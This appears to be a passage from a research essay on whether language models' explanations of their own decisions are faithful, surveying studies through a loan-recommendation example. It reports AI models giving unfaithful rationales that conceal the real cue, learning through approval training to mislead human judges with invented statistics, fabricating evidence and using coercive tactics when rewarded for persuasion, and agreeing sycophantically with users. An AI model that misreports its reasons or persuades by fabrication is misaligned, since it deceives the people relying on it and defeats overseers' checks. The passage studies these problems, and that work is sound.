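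Even read generously, Lindsey's study gives little support for trusting the adviser's account of its own reasons. An injected concept is a strong, foreign signal, yet the best model in the study missed it or failed to name it about 80% of the time. A postcode's influence is part of the model's ordinary processing, so there is nothing unusual to detect.

### Reports that change with the wording

Self-reports can also change when nothing relevant appears to have changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. The models had to rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to neutral, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

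After using the tool, the models lowered their distress ratings by 1.17 points on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had initially reported little distress, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool with a neutral description had less effect, and none for Claude Opus 4.5. The soothing description accounted for most of the drop, since the drop was just as large when the message that followed was neutral. In at least two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to treat such language as cosmetic.

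The task remained impossible throughout, so the ratings did not reflect progress. It is harder to say whether they were unfaithful, because the prompt asked about the model's "current processing state", and reading a soothing description may have changed that state. Szeider acknowledges this possibility but argues that the reports would be unreliable evidence either way. The experiment concerned ratings of distress, not reasons for a decision, so it bears only indirectly on the loan case. It does suggest that if the lender reworded the model's instructions, the model's account of itself might change while its treatment of postcodes stayed the same.

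### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain themselves badly because their training never rewarded them for describing themselves accurately, different training might help. That training would need correct explanations, which people cannot write in advance because the actual reasons depend on the particular model. Researchers have instead derived them from experiments on the model's behaviour.

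Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with single words. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell:

Influence of word *w* = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text with *w* blanked out)

Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Tulu-2 to explain its answers in one of three styles: naming the target word, blanking it out, or replacing it with a word that would reverse the answer. The target was the word with the most influence on the answer. In "I hate waking up early", which the model labels as negative, that might be "hate". The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

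When the larger model judged the sentiment of a text, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14% to 26% for those that named words, from 11% to 20% for those that blanked words out, and from 30% to 60% for those that replaced words. Some scores on other tasks fell. These percentages look low partly because removing one word often leaves the answer unchanged. Even the target words passed the test only about 30% of the time.

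The gains carried over between styles, so a model that had learned to name influential words also became better at deleting or replacing them. Doi and colleagues also found signs of improvement on unfamiliar classification tasks and in explanations of more than one word. A postcode is part of an application's text, so a model trained this way could in principle name it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on themselves. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the model had to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. In another, the model had to predict the effect of altering its internal activity at a particular point. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

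| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Altering internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The gap between the trained models suggests that Qwen3-8B had some privileged access to itself. But a closely related model may explain a model as well as it explains itself. When the task was to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. The targets also describe the model as it was before this training, so strictly speaking the model learns to explain an earlier version of itself.

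Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models for disclosing what had influenced them. They inserted a word or someone's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan did it to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. A model therefore gained nothing by mentioning every insertion or by mentioning none.

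They scored the models by the correlation between influence and mention, which was near zero before training. For inserted words, it rose to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted opinions, it rose to 0.66 and 0.61. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 on opinions, while Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer. Neither model showed any transfer from opinions to words. Cheah and colleagues also warn that they identified the influential insertions only once, before training. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match those original labels.

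They also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, but when asked to explain their answers, they still didn't mention the influence and often said that the inserted word had made no difference. These omissions had been something like confabulation, but after this training they were something like lying, because the models could now identify the influence.

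### What a trained model's word would be worth

Successful training would make both what a model mentions and what it omits better evidence of its actual reasons. Suppose a loan model reached a correlation of 0.66 between reported and actual influence on a balanced set of factors, half of them influential, and made both kinds of error equally often. It would be right about 83% of the time, since (1 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.83. If one factor in ten actually influences a given recommendation, the chance that the postcode mattered would fall from 10% to about 2% if the model didn't mention it, and rise to about 35% if it did. With a correlation of zero, the chance would stay at 10% whether or not the model mentioned the postcode.

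The adviser could not tell which of these models they were talking to. Both could reply "short employment record", but the reply would be much better evidence from one than from the other. The models differ in how they were trained and how they performed in tests, and the adviser could not see either from the conversation. Even an adviser who knew about the training would need to know whether it had covered anything like postcodes, because the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of influence.

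Asking the model would not settle this. Lindsey observes that a model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" without inspecting anything, because its training taught it to say so. It could learn to say "I have been trained to report my actual reasons" in the same way, whether or not that was true. Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanations might lead people to trust models too much, and say that in high-stakes settings people must still check the explanations against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model.

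## Why people accept reasons that are not the actual ones

The adviser does not know how the lender trained or tested its model, so they can judge the rationale only by reading it. People who judge explanations this way tend to notice how sensible the reasons sound, and researchers have measured how much this misleads them.

### What an explainee can check from the text

An explainee can check whether a rationale is coherent, whether it fits what they already know, and whether it would justify the answer. The employment rationale passes all three checks. It does not contradict itself or the application form, which shows eight months in the job. It fits the adviser's experience that lenders often ask about job stability, and it would justify some caution about lending.

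A faithful rationale that cited the postcode would probably do worse on these checks than the unfaithful one. Reading more carefully would not help, because none of the checks involves observing the process that produced the recommendation.

Models might still write differently when they are inventing a justification, and a practised reader might learn the signs. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a test of this on seven open models. Each model either solved maths problems step by step or justified a correct answer that the researchers had supplied. For five of the models, surface features of the text were little better than chance at telling solutions from justifications. A human reader might notice things that the surface measures missed. The clearest evidence was the models' internal activity, which distinguished solutions from justifications in all seven,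 but the adviser cannot see it.

### Wrong answers and false accounts

The adviser could accept a bad recommendation, such as declining an applicant who would have repaid the loan, or accept a false account of how the model reached its recommendation. Either mistake can happen without the other. The lender might have good grounds for declining this application even though the model recommended declining it because of the postcode, and a model could report its own bad reasoning truthfully.

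Most experiments on persuasive explanations measure whether people accept wrong answers, because this requires only questions with known answers. To measure whether people accept false accounts of how a model reached its answer, researchers must also find out what produced that answer. Writers on the subject often shift between these two mistakes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) distinguishes them clearly, but then illustrates the danger of unfaithful explanations with two studies of people who were persuaded of wrong answers.

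One of those studies, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), gave 205 people 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer to each question and a supporting explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what the rating was based on. They cited the explanation in about 65% of cases, and in those cases their average trust was nearly the same for right answers (4.59) as for wrong ones (4.53).

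A model wrote the explanations to support answers that the researchers had assigned, so they were not accounts of its own decisions. The researchers also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so the rest were probably more persuasive than usual. When participants said what they based their trust on, they were reporting the causes of their own judgements, which Nisbett and Wilson warned that people often get wrong.

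The other study, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), used common-sense questions, which people should be able to answer without help. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against possible answers. The researchers then collected 3,000 ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings by people who had seen no argument.

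A supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and by 0.45 on questions of general knowledge. But it lowered the rating of right answers, by 0.26 and 0.44, so the arguments did not simply make people more agreeable. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, people start to wonder whether it is obvious. Right and wrong answers therefore became harder to tell apart, as the gap between their ratings shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general knowledge questions.

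*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured changes in belief directly. It was published the following year as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. Some also saw an explanation by GPT-3. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by an estimated 0.71 points, and by a further 0.32 with an explanation. When the AI called a true headline false, belief fell by an estimated 1.72 points, and by a further 0.72 with an explanation.

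Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

One of their trivia examples seems to have its labels the wrong way round. They label "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange, its real colour, as deceptive. The "honest" explanation mentions corrosion-proof matte black paint. This may be only a slip in the illustration, and the figures above come from the headlines rather than the trivia. But the researchers had checked the explanations themselves, so a plausible false one may have got past them too.

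### When the explainee is a model

A lender with thousands of transcripts might use a second model to review the first model's explanations. A plausible explanation could still mislead the second model, even though boredom or a wish to end the call would not affect its review.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read images and text. Each model judged 180 answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans, of which 96 were wrong. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the explanation. With no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This rate fell by 12.7 percentage points when the answers came with a plain justification, and by 13.8 points when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect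 than plain justifications.

The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just readier to say yes, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

- Discrimination, *d′* = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
- Criterion, *c* = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

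Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means greater readiness to accept. The average rates give these values:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.46 | −0.84 |

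Discrimination hardly changed, but the criterion fell considerably. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the measures for each judge separately. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. A lender who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss the problem.

The judges did pay attention to the content of the explanations. All 14 were more likely to reject an answer when it came with an explanation from a different question. They were apparently checking whether the explanation fitted the answer, and the employment rationale would pass that check. The weakness is not universal, since two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected *more* wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them.

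The experiment concerned wrong answers, which the judges could check against the image. A model reviewing the loan transcript would have no comparable way to check the claim that the employment record led to the recommendation.

### Accepting a false account of the process

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can work out a model's process from its written reasoning. They used reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B produced for simple maths problems. For each sentence they studied, they removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the next step again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the original as dependent on the removed sentence.

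Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which one of the four would change the target if it were missing. Participants also saw how the altered sentence would begin, and could earn a bonus for a high score. They averaged 29%, where guessing would have given 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was correct on only about 40% of those questions.

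In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Another earlier sentence, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is the obvious choice, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the problem itself.

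The example also shows a weakness in the test. A participant who chose the restatement would have been right about where the number belonged in the argument, and wrong only about which deletion would change the next sentence. The low scores may therefore make people's understanding of the mathematics look worse than it is, but they still count against reading such a text as a record of causes. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that participants relied on clues that looked sensible but pointed to the wrong sentence.

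Levy and colleagues did not ask whether people would accept the reasoning as an explanation. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking this. It had 99 people imagine being a reporter who wants help with a headline. Language models suggested headlines in 11 styles, some with the models' reasons and some with reasons the researchers had told the models to falsify. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between the styles when they rated responses one at a time, but they ranked the responses with false reasons lower when they saw them side by side with others.

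The first result is the relevant one because the adviser sees only one rationale. However, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary reasons were true, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If many of the ordinary reasons were also false, participants were comparing two kinds of false reasons.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked a question very close to the adviser's in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed participants DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, along with an explanation, and asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants who saw the reasoning text that R1 had produced before answering found it helpful in 56.5% of cases. Those who instead saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards found it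 helpful in 83.0% of cases.

Readers preferred the later argument as an account of R1's process, even though it could not have been a record of that process. They may have preferred it because it was clearer, since raw reasoning text can be long and untidy. R1's own text may not be faithful either, so readers were not comparing a known true account with a known false one. Each group also had only 25 people.

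None of these experiments measures acceptance directly against faithfulness.

| Study | Did researchers establish what produced the text or answer? | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | No | Trust in the answer |
| Palta and colleagues | No | How likely the answer was |
| Danry and colleagues | No | Whether a statement was true |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Whether the answer was right |
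| Levy and colleagues | Yes, by removing sentences | Which earlier sentence mattered |
| Sharma and colleagues | No, though they had some reasons falsified | Trust in the assistant |
| Palod and colleagues | No | Whether the answer was right, and whether the explanation showed how the AI reached it |

A direct measurement would take rationales that researchers had already tested for faithfulness, for example by planting cues, and compare how often people accepted the faithful and unfaithful ones.

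### Ratings that reward persuasion

A developer who used the ratings in Palod and colleagues' study to choose between explanations would pick the ones that another model wrote afterwards. Bernease Herman had warned of this kind of outcome in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). She distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

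Persuasive explanations can be honest. Herman gives the example of a decision tree that researchers cut from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it. The danger comes from judging explanations by how much users like or understand them. Users tend to trust explanations that match their expectations, so a method can score better by producing explanations that fit a user's mistaken beliefs about the model. Researchers then publish the methods that score well, others copy them, and nobody may notice that the explanations have become less accurate.

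One of Herman's remedies is to make the user's expectations an explicit term in the quantity that a designer tries to minimise:

Penalty = *C* × the sum, over cases, of (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

*C* measures how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the adviser expects the model to refuse anyone who has been in their job for eight months, in either postcode. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The employment explanation predicts a refusal in both postcodes, so its penalty is zero. The postcode explanation predicts a refusal in one and an approval in the other, so its penalty is *C*.

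The designer would also count errors about the model itself. The employment explanation makes one such error, because the model would have recommended approval in the second postcode. The postcode explanation makes none. If both terms have equal weight, the employment explanation totals 1 and the postcode explanation totals *C*, so the faithful postcode explanation has the lower total whenever *C* is below 1. A study that measures only user satisfaction does not count errors about the model, so the employment explanation scores better.

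Herman argued this without an experiment, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence. Models had to explain each decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. One style of prompt made the edits agree more closely with the evidence that people would point to, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often. Larger models improved on both measures, so an explanation that appeals to people is not always less faithful.

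### What makes explainees harder to mislead

People who know the subject are harder to mislead. When Fan and colleagues' participants relied on what they already knew, their trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones, a much larger difference than when they relied on the explanation. But they relied on their own knowledge in only a fifth to a quarter of cases. On easy questions, trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, while on hard questions it was slightly higher for wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they said they knew how to solve the problem and 46.7% when they said they could not.

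Feeling knowledgeable about a topic is a less reliable guide. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge more highly believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation.

Claims that people can check also seem to help them answer correctly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission exam. Participants were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's predictions, and 72.5% of the time when they also saw a language model's explanations. One likely reason is that an LSAT question includes the argument it asks about, so readers can compare the explanation with it. Even so, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

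Flaws and disagreements can make people more cautious. Danry and colleagues' participants believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation, even if true, would not have supported its verdict. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources and inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. They also gave people arguments both for and against an answer. These participants accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% with no explanation, but each group made only about a hundred such judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

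Some people find the inconsistencies themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had guessed wrong. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, learned something by probing it in different ways, or both. The analysis covered only people who succeeded, so it does not show how often this approach works.

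Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, and it may not apply to false accounts of a model's process. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that would convince a layperson. But if the medical reasoning is sound, the doctor is no better able than the layperson to tell whether the model used it. The physician in Agarwal and colleagues' epilepsy example accepts an unfaithful explanation because it makes medical sense. An experienced loan officer might also find the employment rationale more convincing than the adviser does. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning texts improved people's scores.

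Explainees would need evidence about the model itself to tell whether its stated reasons are its actual ones. The model's explanations may supply some, since *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped people predict its answers to altered questions. Comparing cases could help more. Someone who read both of the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues describe could become suspicious without knowing much about lending, but an applicant's adviser will usually have only that applicant's file.

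## How much acceptance shows, and how seeking approval weakens it

An adviser who has only one file cannot compare cases, but their saying "that makes sense" might still be weak evidence that the rationale is faithful. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same adviser would have accepted an unfaithful rationale.

### Weighing a "yes"

Let *F* mean that the rationale is faithful, *U* that it is unfaithful, and *A* that the adviser accepts it. P(*F* | *A*) is then the probability that the rationale is faithful, given that the adviser accepts it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

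P(*F* | *A*) = P(*F*) × P(*A* | *F*) / P(*A*)

P(*U* | *A*) = P(*U*) × P(*A* | *U*) / P(*A*)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(*A*):

P(*F* | *A*) / P(*U* | *A*) = [P(*F*) / P(*U*)] × [P(*A* | *F*) / P(*A* | *U*)]

The first bracket is the prior odds that the rationale is faithful, meaning the odds before the adviser responds. The second compares the adviser's acceptance rates for faithful and unfaithful rationales. If the two rates are equal, acceptance doesn't change the odds, however sincere the adviser is.

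None of the experiments on what people accept measured these two rates, so the numbers here are illustrative. Each row starts from a 50% chance that the rationale is faithful.

| | Faithful rationales accepted | Unfaithful rationales accepted | Chance of faithfulness after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds sound sensible | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| The actual reason is embarrassing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
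| The adviser is rarely fooled | 0.8 | 0.042 | 95% |

In the first row, the odds rise only from 1:1 to 4:3, because the adviser accepts most rationales of either kind.

In the second row, the actual reason is something like the postcode, which the adviser would usually challenge. The adviser refuses 80% of faithful rationales and 40% of unfaithful ones. Acceptance is therefore evidence against faithfulness, cutting the odds to a third of what they were, while a refusal would raise the probability to 67%.

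The third row starts from a target probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. To reach it, the adviser can accept unfaithful rationales at a rate of no more than 0.8 / 19, or about 0.042 (roughly one in 24). Even if the adviser accepted every faithful rationale, this limit would rise only to 1 / 19, or about 0.053.

Acceptance is therefore strong evidence only if the explainee almost never accepts unfaithful rationales. An adviser who had placed hundreds of clients with this lender and noticed which postcodes did badly might come close to that standard, but an adviser who judges by whether the reason sounds sensible will not.

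The probability that an accepted rationale is faithful also depends on how many rationales are faithful to begin with. If only one in five is, acceptance at the rates in the first row raises the probability from 20% to 25%. Average rates can also mislead. An adviser who accepts 80% of faithful rationales overall may accept nearly all the respectable ones and hardly any of the embarrassing ones, which a lender has most reason to worry about.

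### When the explainer can try again

So far the model has had one attempt. In most chat programs, an adviser who is not satisfied can say so, and the model will offer something else. Suppose that it may try three times and that the conversation ends at the first acceptance. If the adviser accepts each attempt with probability *a*, the chance of an acceptance within *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

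With the rates from the first row, the probability of acceptance within three attempts is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 for an explainer that offers only faithful rationales and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for one that offers only unfaithful ones. The ratio is now 1.06, so acceptance raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to about 51%. For acceptance to raise it to 95% under this stopping rule, the adviser could accept no more than about 1.8% of unfaithful rationales at each attempt, less than half the earlier limit.

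The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so a refusal doesn't affect how the adviser judges the next rationale. After two refusals, a real adviser might be more suspicious, or tired enough to accept any rationale.

It also assumes that a faithful explainer has a new reason to offer each time. Often a faithful explainer will have only one reason and can only repeat it, while an explainer that invents reasons can keep offering new ones. If repetition never changes the adviser's mind, the faithful explainer's acceptance rate stays where it was after one attempt.

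| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both explainers can offer new rationales | 57% | 51% |
| The faithful explainer has only one reason | 57% | 46% |
| That one reason is also embarrassing | 25% | 18% |

These figures apply to someone who knows only that the adviser accepted in the end. The compliance officer, who has the transcript, can also see the refusals. If both explainers can offer new rationales, an acceptance at the first attempt still gives a 57% probability that the explainer is faithful. An acceptance at the third attempt gives only 25%. Two refusals followed by an acceptance are three times as likely with an unfaithful explainer (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096) as with a faithful one (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032).

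### Selection before the conversation starts

The officer cannot see refusals that happened before the conversation. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A simpler method, best-of-*N*, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates *N* answers, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

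Best-of-*N* sampling is much like the adviser's three attempts, except that a reward model scores the candidates and the adviser sees only the one with the highest score. Training applies the same selection across many conversations. If raters tend to approve of rationales about employment and object to rationales about postcodes, the model will give more rationales about employment, even to advisers who have never refused one.

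Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong this selection is in an idealised version of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. For a model that chooses between one faithful and one unfaithful rationale, it follows that:

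Odds of the faithful rationale after training = odds before training × e^(β(*r*_F − *r*_U))

This has the same form as the formula for acceptance. For example, if the rewards in the embarrassing case equal the acceptance rates (0.2 for the postcode and 0.6 for the employment record) and β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the faithful rationale by e^(−2), or about 0.14. The chance that the model gives the faithful rationale then falls from 50% to 12%. If the adviser accepts the rationale, the chance that it is the faithful one falls further, to about 4%.

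Training can also affect the other half of the acceptance formula. A model may learn to write more convincing unfaithful rationales, as well as to give them more often, and the adviser will then accept them at a rate above 0.6.

Reward models cannot correct for this by themselves, because they score only the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the resulting preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias".

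### What approval training did in experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, using reward models built from different sets of human judgements. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

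Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The judges also approved far more of the wrong outputs.

| | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
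| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

We can roughly estimate the loss from the first row if we assume that the judges approved 80% of right answers both before and after training. Approval would then have raised the probability that an answer was right from 50% to 66% before training, but only to 55% afterwards.

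The trained models had become better at appearing correct. One backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, which a judge cited as a reason for agreeing. One faulty program passed all four tests that a judge had written for it but only 26.8% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But their time was limited, and the experiment concerned wrong answers rather than false accounts of how a model reached them.

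Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied false accounts directly in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. In their "Math Book" task, Llama-3.1-8B was given a problem and its solution, and was told to solve the problem without using that solution. In their "BiasQA" task, the model was told to fill a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about professions. As a counterfactual test, Ferreira and colleagues removed the forbidden information.

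The reward models scored correct answers higher than wrong ones, but among correct answers they scored those that did not acknowledge using the solution higher. With best-of-16 selection, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. On BiasQA, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and acknowledgements from 23.3% to 30.3%.

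The Math Book figures look worse than they are, because best-of-16 also improved accuracy when the solution was missing, and the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0. Comparing individual responses gives better evidence. Ferreira and colleagues counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer without acknowledging the cue and the model gave a different answer without the cue. The number of unfaithful responses grew steadily with *N* on both tasks and with both reward models, as one would expect if extra attempts favour unfaithful explanations.

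Training on the reward models' preferences had less consistent effects. Unfaithful responses on BiasQA rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model and fell slightly, to 13.2%, with the other. Whether this training increases unfaithfulness therefore depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried giving the reward model the information it lacked. Whenever removing the cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the cue. Training on the resulting preferences cut the 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding the sentence. The improvement on Math Book was smaller, and the method works only for cues that researchers already suspect and can remove.

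Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, found similar behaviour in newer reward models. They gave two highly ranked reward models a balanced mixture of right and wrong responses, some of which relied on a hint. The responses that the reward models accepted were more often correct than faithful, by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in programming. They also found a warning sign of hint use that can be detected without knowing the hint. They interrupted models after each step of reasoning and measured how far they had already settled on an answer. Models that were exploiting a hint tended to settle early and still write the remaining steps.

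The researchers had set the acceptance threshold to maximise accuracy, so some gap was to be expected. But the reward models favoured faithful responses more, without becoming less accurate, when they were given a plain warning that a response probably did not match the model's internal decision-making. A numerical estimate of the risk worked less well.

### When persuasion is the explicit goal

In these experiments, developers wanted good answers and got persuasive ones as a side effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion itself. Their models played prosecutors in trials from the historical records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tried to convince another model playing a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Apart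 from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

Training Qwen3-4B increased the average shift in a juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 when the juror began at 0.1. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

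The trained models were also worse at recognising fabricated claims when asked whether the claims were true, so some of the fabrication may have been closer to confabulation than to lying. But when Wei and colleagues trained models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics.

Penalising those tactics worked better, cutting their number by more than half, but the juror's belief shifted much less than after training without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to update a belief. Distortions of the evidence were harder to remove.

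This was a persuasion dialogue from the start, and the prosecutor had no decision of its own to explain. But a developer who scores explanations by whether people accept them gives the model much the same goal as the prosecutor had. The adviser may think they are in an explanation dialogue with a model that was rewarded in training for winning persuasion dialogues.

### Where approval favours the truth

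If people prefer faithful rationales, the same selection makes those rationales more common instead. For example, if raters accept 80% of faithful rationales and 60% of unfaithful ones, training with β = 5 would raise the share of faithful ones from 50% to 73%.

Shapira and colleagues tested this symmetry on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. When an adviser asks a model "Was it the short employment record?", the model may therefore say yes partly because agreement was rewarded more highly.

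Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the two-rationale example, this penalty is the difference between the rewards, so subtracting 0.4 from the reward for the employment rationale would return the odds to even. But whoever sets the penalty would first have to know that the employment rationale was the unfaithful one.

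Wen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the reward depended on whether the answer was right. The models answered correctly more often, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. Their arguments were generally unconvincing, since nothing had rewarded the arguments, and this left many judges unsure. When raters can check a claim, the reward depends more on whether the claim is true. They can often check a sum or a quotation, but not the loan model's account of its own reasons.

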